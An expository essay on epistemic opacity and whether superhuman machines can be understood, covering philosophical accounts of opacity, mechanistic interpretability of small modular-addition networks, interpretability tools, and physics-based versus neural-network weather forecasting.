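# Whether machines that outperform people can still be understood

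## What it means to understand a machine

Whether people can understand machines that outperform them is a question in the philosophy of science and in research on artificial intelligence (AI). It arises wherever people rely on a machine for results they could not produce themselves, or not nearly as well, such as the shape of a protein, a chess move, or decisions on several million loan applications. Kleinberg, a computer scientist, and Mullainathan, an economist, claimed in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015) that we have, "perhaps for the first time ever, built machines we do not understand". They reasoned that programmers understand each individual step because they wrote the programs, but that a machine takes billions of steps and nobody can foresee from the program what all those steps will produce.

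Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main example is a lender. An algorithm (a fixed procedure for turning inputs into an output) works through millions of past loan applications and picks up the patterns that marked the loans worth granting. People could hardly read that many applications, and would make worse decisions if they did. But a customer who was turned down wants to know what to change in next year's application. An executive wants to know whether an algorithm that does well in the United Kingdom will also do well in Brazil. A data scientist wants to know which further facts about customers are worth collecting. Kleinberg and Mullainathan hold that nobody has a good answer to any of these questions, however accurate the algorithm's decisions are.

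A customer who is refused a loan can perhaps still get a useful explanation, even if the lender doesn't understand how its algorithm works. The lender can rerun the algorithm on altered copies of the application, with a higher income or one debt fewer, until the decision changes, then tell the customer which change made the difference. But this doesn't show whether the change would make the customer more likely to repay, and tests on British applications can't establish how well the algorithm would perform in Brazil.

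The words "first time ever" are also open to doubt. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) places the break in the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculations that use random sampling) on electronic computers and people could no longer follow every step from theory to result. Those scientists still chose their own equations, whereas nobody chooses the rule a modern loan algorithm uses to approve or reject applicants. The puzzle has persisted since 2015. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, October 2026), an encyclopedia entry, reports that even computer scientists struggle to explain why AI applications give certain outputs, or why some models do so well on data they were not trained on.

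### Programs, neural networks and training

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In an ordinary program, a person wrote each instruction for a reason, so a reader of payroll software can find the lines that deduct tax. A neural network is also a program, but the part that people write is short and much the same for every task. It makes the computer multiply the inputs by certain numbers, add up the products, apply a simple rule to the sum and pass the result to the next layer, which repeats the process. An automatic procedure called training, not a programmer, sets these numbers, which are the network's parameters. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the match.

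Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* introduces larger networks through the simplest case, the perceptron of 1958. A perceptron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, a lender uses one with three inputs: income in tens of thousands of pounds, years in the present job, and missed payments. The parameters that weight these inputs start at 2, 1 and −3, and the threshold is 4. An applicant with an income of £30,000, two years in the job and one missed payment scores 2×3 + 1×2 − 3×1 = 5, so the answer is to lend. But this borrower defaulted, so the training rule subtracts a tenth of each input from the matching parameter, which leaves 1.7, 0.8 and −3.1. The same applicant now scores 5.1 + 1.6 − 3.1 = 3.6, and the answer is no. Repeating such corrections over thousands of records gives the lender a working rule that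 nobody wrote.

People can still read a rule with three parameters. The ratio of 3.1 to 1.7 means that one missed payment weighs about as much as £18,000 of income, and a loan officer can judge whether that is sensible. Modern networks have many layers, so each weighted sum becomes an input to many others, and a single parameter seldom has a meaning that a person could state.

Engineers can build a machine without knowing what it has learned. Creel points out that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Engineers wrote the first and can explain every line, but the second exists only as a long list of parameter values.

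Even the learning process is harder to understand than it looks. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of seeing how a finished network makes its predictions from that of seeing how training produced the network. The second difficulty remains even with full access to the training mechanism, and the paper examines the complexity of the process as a possible source. In the lender's case, anyone can follow one correction by a tenth, but the combined effect of a million corrections is much harder to see.

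### Superhuman performance

Superhuman performance means results on a stated task that the best people cannot match in speed, scale or quality. The task must be stated because a machine can be superhuman at only one thing, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, algorithms are superhuman in speed. They discard all but 100 of the 600 million collisions that the detectors register each second. AlphaFold 2 is superhuman in scale. According to Beisbart, this neural network has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. A machine is superhuman in quality when its answer is better than the best person's, however long that person takes.

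Speed by itself does not make a machine hard to understand. In a 2004 book, Humphreys described models as opaque when they run too fast for people to follow in detail. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet a programmer can understand it by reading the code and the logs afterwards. The physicists at the collider have a different worry about the neural networks they are considering, which would sort collisions faster than the older procedures. Some of them called the change "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct from such a network why one collision counted as interesting and another did not.

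An expert normally checks an answer against her own judgement, but this check is less reliable when the machine's judgement is better than hers, and not just faster or applied to more cases. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a data scientist deciding what facts to collect for an algorithm. She could collect those she would find useful herself, but the algorithm works differently and already outperforms her, so her sense of what is useful is a poor guide.

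### Opacity

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge and its justification. It is essentially opaque to them if they could never know all these elements, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody can examine and justify every element of the computation.

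Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person. San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and that a process can be opaque to a person at one time and clear to her later, after she has studied it. Essential opacity depends on her capacities, which San Pedro assumes do not change. Humphreys nonetheless tied essential opacity to a time in a 2011 version of the definition, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). This makes sense if, as Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, opacity is essential only to the extent that a person has no realistic means of overcoming her limits, since a new instrument may provide those means. The claim that nobody understands a machine is therefore incomplete without details of who has tried, with what tools, and by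 when.

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) lists three different reasons people fail to understand how a machine works. A company or a government may keep the workings secret, the person may lack the training to read code, or the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts a great many quantities at once, may not match the scale and style of human reasoning. A court order can end the secrecy and a programming course can teach someone to read code, but the mismatch remains even for the engineers who built the system and have every file.

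*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado 2021) criticizes accounts descended from Humphreys for tracing opacity to some shortcoming of the person, whether too little skill, poor practice or human nature itself. Alvarado argues that such limits cannot explain some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning, because it neither arises from them nor varies with them. An example from Creel can illustrate this. Cosmic rays strike a telescope hanging from a balloon and flip bits in its electronics, corrupting the data. If the hardware keeps no record of the flip, a person with perfect memory and endless patience is no better off than anyone else. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* also denies that human limits are the cause, but it blames simulation developers for neglecting good software engineering.

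Alvarado means the objection to cover machine learning too. But the parameters of a finished network, unlike a vanished bit-flip, are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can print them. The code that uses them may also be short and tidy. If people cannot understand such a network, missing records and messy code are not the main reason.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, identifies a weakness in Humphreys's definition of opacity, which is that it is unclear what counts as an "element" of a computation. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given time, they are few enough for a scientist to know, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each of them is relevant. Either way, the definition misses something that people have in mind when they complain of opacity,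 which Beisbart calls understanding.

### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding a machine" can mean at least four things: knowing how people built it, tracing the steps of a single run, explaining its method, and predicting what it will do in new cases. Long multiplication is simple enough to illustrate all four, using 47 × 36 as an example.

Someone may know how a pupil acquired the procedure for multiplying. A teacher wrote a rule on the board (multiply by the units digit, write a zero, multiply by the tens digit, add) and the pupil memorised it. An engineer could instead train a neural network on a million worked products. She would know just as exactly how she had built the network, but that knowledge would include nothing about zeros or carrying.

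Tracing means following every step of one run. Suppose a pupil is multiplying 47 by 36. Six times 7 is 42, so she writes 2 and carries 4. Six times 4 is 24, and adding the 4 makes 28, so the first line is 282. She starts the second line with a zero. Three times 7 is 21, so she writes 1 and carries 2. Three times 4 is 12, and adding the 2 makes 14, so the second line is 1410. The two lines add up to 1692. A nine-year-old can do all of this correctly without knowing what the zero is for.

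An account of a method explains how it produces its results, in a form that a person can hold in mind and use. For long multiplication, the account is short. The product 47 × 36 is 47 × 30 plus 47 × 6, because 36 is 30 + 6, and the row for the 3 ends in a zero because the 3 stands for thirty. The same idea applies to every long multiplication.

Someone who has this account can also predict new cases, including cases where something goes wrong. If the pupil forgets the zero, her second line reads 141 and her total is 423. This error is predictable because she has in effect multiplied 47 by 3 + 6, which is 9. Beisbart, drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, argues that a central part of understanding is the ability to infer what would happen under changed conditions.

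People can predict a result without being able to explain it. A shopkeeper who has noticed that the product of two whole numbers ending in 5 also ends in 5 can predict that last digit without knowing why. LIME, a 2016 tool that Creel discusses, does something similar for programs that classify cases. It fits a simple weighted sum to the program's answers, and can give a doctor a rationale for a diagnosis without anyone looking inside the program. People can also know all of a system's rules and still struggle to understand its behaviour. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A child can learn the complete rules in a minute, but Beisbart notes that people find it hard to understand how the outcomes arise.

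The same sum shows the difference between a machine's process, meaning its inner workings, and its product, which may be a forecast, a move, an answer or a proof. Someone who knows nothing about long multiplication can check 1692 by dividing it by 36 to get 47, and the check works no matter who or what produced the number. Greif makes a similar distinction for scientific models: a model with obscure workings may give intelligible predictions, while a person who learns how a model works may still not see what it represents in the world.

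When people can't explain how a machine works, they rely on a substitute for understanding, such as a track record, a test, a mechanical check or an emergency stop. Division, for example, is a mechanical check on multiplication. Beisbart thinks AlphaFold 2's track record seems good enough to justify believing its next prediction. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think people may never follow their automated systems step by step and may have to settle for a robust sense of when to trust them. The executive's question shows the limits of a track record, because a record of British loans is evidence about British borrowers and may not apply to others.

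### "Understandable in principle"

People often say that a machine is understandable in principle, and they mean at least three different things by it. They may mean that somebody could trace every step, or that an account of the method short enough for a person to understand exists, even if nobody has found it. The most demanding meaning is that people could find such an account with feasible effort. Given the records, somebody could trace almost any digital computation. That doesn't guarantee that a short account exists, and certain impossibility theorems bear on whether one does. Even if one exists, finding it may take more effort than anyone can manage.

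The three senses are easy to confuse. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque in principle if no human can understand it. Their grounds include undiscovered natural laws and programs that have partly set their own parameters without human oversight. But people can fully trace a network of that sort, and someone may later discover the unknown laws. Readers therefore learn little from the label "opaque in principle" unless the writer specifies which of the three senses applies.

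Humphreys distrusts the phrase "in principle" altogether. The philosopher Manfred Stöckler had written that, in principle, people could work out everything in a simulation without computers, and Humphreys calls such remarks a "philosophical fantasy". For many purposes the complaint is fair, because a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting. Working through a neural network by hand would also take too long. If a network has a billion parameters and uses each of them once per answer, a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleep, would need about 317 years to work out a single answer.

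One way to test whether we understand any machine is to imagine a person doing its whole calculation on paper, with unlimited time. Would she then know why the answer is right? Because she has unlimited time, the speed and scale of the calculation can't explain anything she still doesn't understand at the end.

In his 2004 book, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel disagrees. The examination could take longer than a lifetime, and a person who finished it might still not see how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result. That person would also have followed only one of a vast number of possible runs, possibly one that stops immediately with an error message.

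Beisbart reaches a similar verdict with a thought experiment about "super-scientist Susan", who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. Susan knows that a variable v was above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1. But she may not grasp that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She would also have to recalculate to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, made the same point about a glass of water. If you followed every molecule by computer, "all you would have would be a mountain of computer tape", and nothing in it would pick out turbulence or temperature.

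Long multiplication fails the test if the person has only her sheet of paper. The nine-year-old has done the whole calculation but cannot say why the answer is right. However, any teacher can explain why in one line, so the procedure is understandable in all three senses.

Asking why a trained network is right raises two questions. The first is why these parameters and this input give this output, which the person can answer after her 317 years because she has done the sums. The second, which she does not learn to answer by doing the sums, is why outputs from these parameters keep matching the facts, such as which loans people repay or what shapes proteins have.

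During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony had large mathematical tables computed by hand. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how each human computer needed to understand only her own step, while a leading mathematician surveyed the whole and could in principle check any part of it. The mathematician understood the method before the calculations began. When the training of a neural network begins, nobody has a comparable account of how the trained network will work. Someone has to work that out afterwards from the parameters, if such an account exists. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) finds that opacity in Humphreys's sense accounts for only part of what scientists complain about, and that another part is a current lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Researchers disagree about how far that still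 makes neural networks black boxes.

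## A small neural network decoded in full

Researchers have found a higher-level description of this kind for at least one trained network, which adds pairs of numbers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains the network's method. The work is an example of interpretability research, which studies a trained network's internal activity to find out how it produces its outputs. The network isn't superhuman, since a schoolchild can do the same sums. The simple task makes it a good test case, because everyone knows the right answers and a computer can quickly check every possible input.

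The network's task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It receives each number as a bare label, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a little over 200,000 parameters. An attention step combines information about the two inputs, 512 simple units called neurons process it, and a final step scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

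Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, like a pupil who had memorised a list of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### How the network adds

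The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that each number's two coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. The trained network stores coordinates like these for several circles. On each circle, the angle from one number to the next is w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

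Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of subtracting 113. The network has only the coordinates to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity compares this angle with the angle of each candidate answer c:

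cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. Among the 113 candidates for c, only the right answer gives such an angle.

To add 100 and 50 at frequency 14, the network starts with their coordinates, (−0.768, 0.640) and (0.341, 0.940). The first identity gives −0.768 × 0.341 − 0.640 × 0.940, or about −0.86, and the second gives 0.640 × 0.341 − 0.768 × 0.940, or about −0.50. The number 37 is at exactly this point on the circle, so its score is 1. But 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of this size come within about three degrees of a full turn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness of a single circle, where neighbours of the right answer also score highly. The network overcomes this by adding the scores from all its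 circles.

| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

The five waves all peak at 37 and largely cancel elsewhere. (The table counts them equally, whereas the trained network gives some more weight than others.)

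### The evidence for this account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network's parameters and activity. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six appeared with any strength in the stored coordinates, and later parts of the network used five of those. In each of 433 neurons, out of 512, a single frequency accounted for most of the activity. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each of the five frequencies, reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's scores across every pair of inputs and every candidate answer.

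Patterns like these could be by-products of some other method, so the team also removed parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's errors much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When the team deleted everything except the five, the network's loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) fell by 70%, so the deleted parts had been slightly hurting its performance.

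The account also explains the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised and did not use them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the wave method gradually took over on the training pairs, although results on unseen pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers then faded, and the network began to answer the unseen pairs correctly. The cause appears to be weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours the method that can work with smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never made the jump. Even so, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

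They also did not explain why training produces waves at all. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that researchers have seen similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic, but still calls a precise theory of how the waves arise an open problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a neuron-by-neuron explanation in which the parameters' random starting values determine which frequencies a network ends up with.

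### A rival method for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They call the method described by Nanda's team the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the coordinates of the two inputs, which gives the midpoint between their points on the circle.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 in clock arithmetic, and every other pair that does so also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. To find the sum, the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

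The method breaks down when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 and the midpoint between 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock face, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the scores multiplies the Clock's cos(w(a + b − c)) by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

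Small changes in design could change which method a network learned. Networks with adjustable attention tended towards the Clock, while those with fixed attention tended towards the Pizza. By a strict test, only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those methods.

Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single, more abstract method. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that you can identify any whole number below 91 from its remainders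 after dividing by 7 and 13. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found the Pizza's midpoints in a network that Zhong's team had published as a Clock. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

This dispute does not undermine the removal tests by Nanda's team, because both methods produce scores that peak where cos(w(a + b − c)) does. The middle step, where the network combines its two inputs, is in doubt. An account can therefore pass demanding tests and still be wrong about part of the process.

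Whether a network has one explanation also depends on what people want explained. The same account of waves and peaks explains why both methods give the right answers, but people who want to know which sums the network is most likely to get wrong also need to know about the midpoints. The argument for a single shared method assumes that neurons respond to simple waves, so it doesn't obviously extend to the networks that store numbers along lines or other curves.

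Some of this knowledge carries over to new cases. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a network trained on a larger arithmetic task that included modular addition, and found a neuron whose activity almost perfectly matched the wave that theory predicts.

### Tools for larger networks

Nanda and colleagues could recognise the method because mathematicians already understood the task. Researchers studying larger networks often don't know what method to look for, so they rely on more general tools.

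A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as the length of a sentence, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still reminds researchers of this limit.

To test what a network uses, researchers change some of its internal activity and see how the output changes, as Nanda's team did by removing frequencies. They can also record activity while a language model reads one text and insert it while the model reads another. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers have located stored facts this way, but that they could sometimes change the same fact by editing a different place. In other experiments, researchers switched off one part of a model and other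 parts took over its work, so a part may matter even if removing it has no effect.

Both tools work best when researchers already have something to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates. It is a second network, trained to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item is a feature, a pattern of activity that represents something, such as a concept. They turned to this tool because single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things.

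Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which the lists can mislead. An item for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific item for that word activates instead. A longer list may split one item into several, which are only sometimes more informative. Often fewer than half the items stay the same when the training is repeated from a different random start, so researchers can't assume that either list contains the network's own working parts. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether removing each item removes the concept from the output, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else.

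### Testing the tools on a known machine

Such tools are hard to evaluate when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The chip was used in the Apple I and has 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). The researchers had its full wiring diagram and a simulation that recorded the state of every transistor as the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

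They removed transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases the removal had no effect, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Some other transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, which that game happened to need while starting up and the others didn't, but a naive researcher might claim to have discovered a "Donkey Kong transistor".

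Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of the examples Jonas and Kording show is directly related to brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but for one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors at once picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but it didn't reveal how the chip uses them.

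All the methods missed the organisation that engineering students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out. Those circuits consist of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording had perfect data, so more data wouldn't have helped. *A dynamical perspective* draws a similar lesson for cell biology, where researchers have large amounts of data about gene activity but often lack a satisfying account of how genes regulate one another.

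Removal tests may work better on other systems than they did on the chip. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that the right hypothesis about its structure would be fairly easy to test. The adding network did only one thing, and Nanda's team had a precise hypothesis about how it worked, but large networks usually meet neither condition.

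### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how well people understand a network. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is but requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of those runs. Their understanding is better if the proof is shorter and the accuracy it guarantees is closer to the true figure.

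Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy the number that receives the most. On average they are right 99.92% of the time. Proving a network's accuracy by running it on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. But the order of the numbers hardly affects the result, and if a network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones. A proof that uses these facts takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy.

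Shorter proofs guaranteed much less. A proof that took about 2 million operations guaranteed only 70.2%, because it replaced parts of the network with simplified descriptions and had to assume that whatever they left out did as much harm as possible. In practice, the omitted details are small and mostly cancel out or do little harm. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. If so, even a correct account of a method may not lead to a short proof that it works.

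Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used proof length to show a gap in the accounts of the adding networks. Nanda's and Zhong's teams had described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. The only way to check that layer was to run it on every input, so by that standard nobody understood it. Yip and colleagues found that in Pizza networks the neurons together estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to roughly the wave that the method needs. With this description they could calculate an upper limit on the layer's error from its parameters, without trying every input.

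*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But they require a mathematical definition of a correct output, which is easy to write for sums but hard for most things people ask of a language model. A short proof may also teach people little. Gross and colleagues say theirs produced no fundamentally new insights into the networks.

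Nobody has yet produced a proof of this kind for a large network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how, in principle, to build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that looks for features across several layers. One source of error in such a proof is that several features can act on the same neuron at once. Even if each feature is clear, researchers therefore also need to know how the features combine.

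## Weather forecasting by equations and by neural networks

Two kinds of machine now forecast the weather better than any person. Physics models use equations that scientists wrote, while learned models are neural networks trained on past weather. Both predict wind, pressure, temperature and humidity around the globe, so comparing them helps separate the quality of a forecast from people's understanding of how the machine produced it.

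### Forecasting with the laws of physics

A physics model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of boxes. For each box it stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity, and it uses equations to calculate how fast each is changing. The equations require air that leaves one box to enter another. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, while the Earth's rotation deflects it and friction slows it. It cools as it rises and expands, and it warms when water vapour condenses.

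The computer multiplies each rate by a short time step, adds the result to the present value and repeats the calculation from the new values. Suppose a west wind of 10 metres per second blows over a town, and the air 100 kilometres to the west is 2 degrees colder. The town's temperature falls by 10 × 2/100,000, or 0.0002 degrees a second, so over a ten-minute step the model lowers it by 0.12 degrees.

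The steps have to be short, because the calculation becomes unstable if a signal can cross more than one box in a single step. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran ICON, a German physics model, with boxes 20 kilometres wide. ICON calculates sound waves, so it needed steps of 36 seconds, in which sound travels about 12 kilometres. With 2.5-kilometre boxes, it needed steps of 4.5 seconds.

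Many clouds are smaller than even these boxes. Physics models estimate the effect of such small-scale processes with separate formulas called parameterizations. A common one sets the cloudy share of a box at 1 − √((1 − h)/(1 − c)), where h is the relative humidity and c is the humidity at which clouds start to form. If c is 0.8 and h is 0.95, half the box is cloudy. Modellers can explain from physics why damper air holds more cloud, but they don't derive the 0.8 from the laws of motion. They adjust such numbers until the results fit observations.

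### From Richardson to the first computer forecasts

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, tried this method by hand during the First World War, while serving with an ambulance unit in France. He took observations from 20 May 1910 and spent about six weeks calculating how conditions in central Europe would change over six hours. He calculated that the pressure at one place in Bavaria would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the difference between ordinary pressure and the pressure in the eye of the most intense typhoon on record, but the measured pressure had hardly changed. Richardson published the failure in full in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922).

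The Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the calculation on a computer, and explained the failure in *The Emergence of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2006). Richardson's method was essentially sound, but his starting data contained small errors in the wind observations. In the real atmosphere, air flowing into a column at some heights almost cancels the air flowing out at others. The errors upset this balance, so Richardson calculated a large net flow into the column. A real imbalance like this sends out fast waves and soon reverses, but Richardson assumed that the initial rate of pressure change would last for six hours. When Lynch smoothed the starting data to remove the fast waves, the same method gave a fall of about 1 hPa. He could locate the mistake because Richardson had explained what each number was for.

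Richardson also imagined a way to do the work in time. He pictured 64,000 human computers seated around a vast hall with a map of the world on its walls. Each would work on one equation, or part of one, for one region. A conductor in the middle would shine a rosy light on those running ahead and a blue light on those falling behind. Like de Prony's calculators, each person would need to understand only their own step.

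A team that included Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann produced the first computer forecasts in 1950 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. They used one simplified equation, in which the wind carries the air's spin at a middle level of the atmosphere. The equation left out the fast waves that had ruined Richardson's forecast. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce, including the time spent handling punched cards. In 2008 Lynch and a colleague repeated one of the forecasts on a mobile phone in less than a second.

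The phone is much faster than ENIAC or Richardson, but its forecast is no harder to understand. Anyone who worked through it on paper would know why the answer should be roughly right, because they would understand what each quantity represents and what makes it change. This is the clearest case of a machine doing a task faster than people while they still understand the method.

### Why large physics models are harder to understand

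Modern physics models are much bigger, and their parts interact. In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that scientists often cannot trace an error in a climate model to any one component. Climate models simulate the atmosphere much as weather models do, but over decades and with the oceans and ice included. Scientists build the components separately and then adjust them until the whole model performs well, so each component's success comes to depend on the quirks of the others.

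Suppose a model's clouds reflect 5 watts per square metre too much sunlight, while its ground absorbs 5 watts too much. The two errors cancel, so the temperature comes out right. A team that corrects only the clouds will make the forecast worse, and may conclude that the old cloud formula was better.

Weather forecasting partly solves this problem. In *Using Numerical Weather Prediction to Assess Climate Models* (2007), Rodwell and Palmer started models from observed weather and examined the errors that appeared almost at once, before the components had much time to affect one another. This let them identify faulty settings for how rising clouds mix with the surrounding air. Lenhard and Winsberg's argument is therefore stronger for errors that build up over years than for those that appear within hours. In both cases, people still know which physical laws the model contains, even when they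 can't explain a particular mistake.

### How a neural network makes a forecast

GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, contains none of these equations. It learned from ERA5, a record of past weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics model has long been the usual standard of comparison. ERA5 combines observations with a physics model, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured. The laws of physics therefore still shaped GraphCast's training examples.

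GraphCast starts from the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Each state gives the weather at about a million points on a grid of latitude and longitude, with 37 levels above the ground. These points crowd together near the poles, which is why GraphCast uses a different layout internally, according to *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026). GraphCast converts the weather into 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points spread almost evenly over the globe.

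GraphCast then updates these numbers 16 times. In each round, every point combines its own numbers with information from the points it is linked to, some nearby and some far away. A final stage converts the result into the expected weather change over the next six hours and adds it to the current state. GraphCast then uses this forecast as input and repeats the process, so a ten-day forecast takes forty runs.

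GraphCast's training data covered 1979 to 2017. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and that its training took the equivalent of 896 days on one of Google's specialised chips. A single forecast state contains over 200 million values, several times the number of parameters.

Lam and colleagues introduced GraphCast in *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023). GraphCast was more accurate than the European Centre's best single physics forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different quantities, heights and times ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

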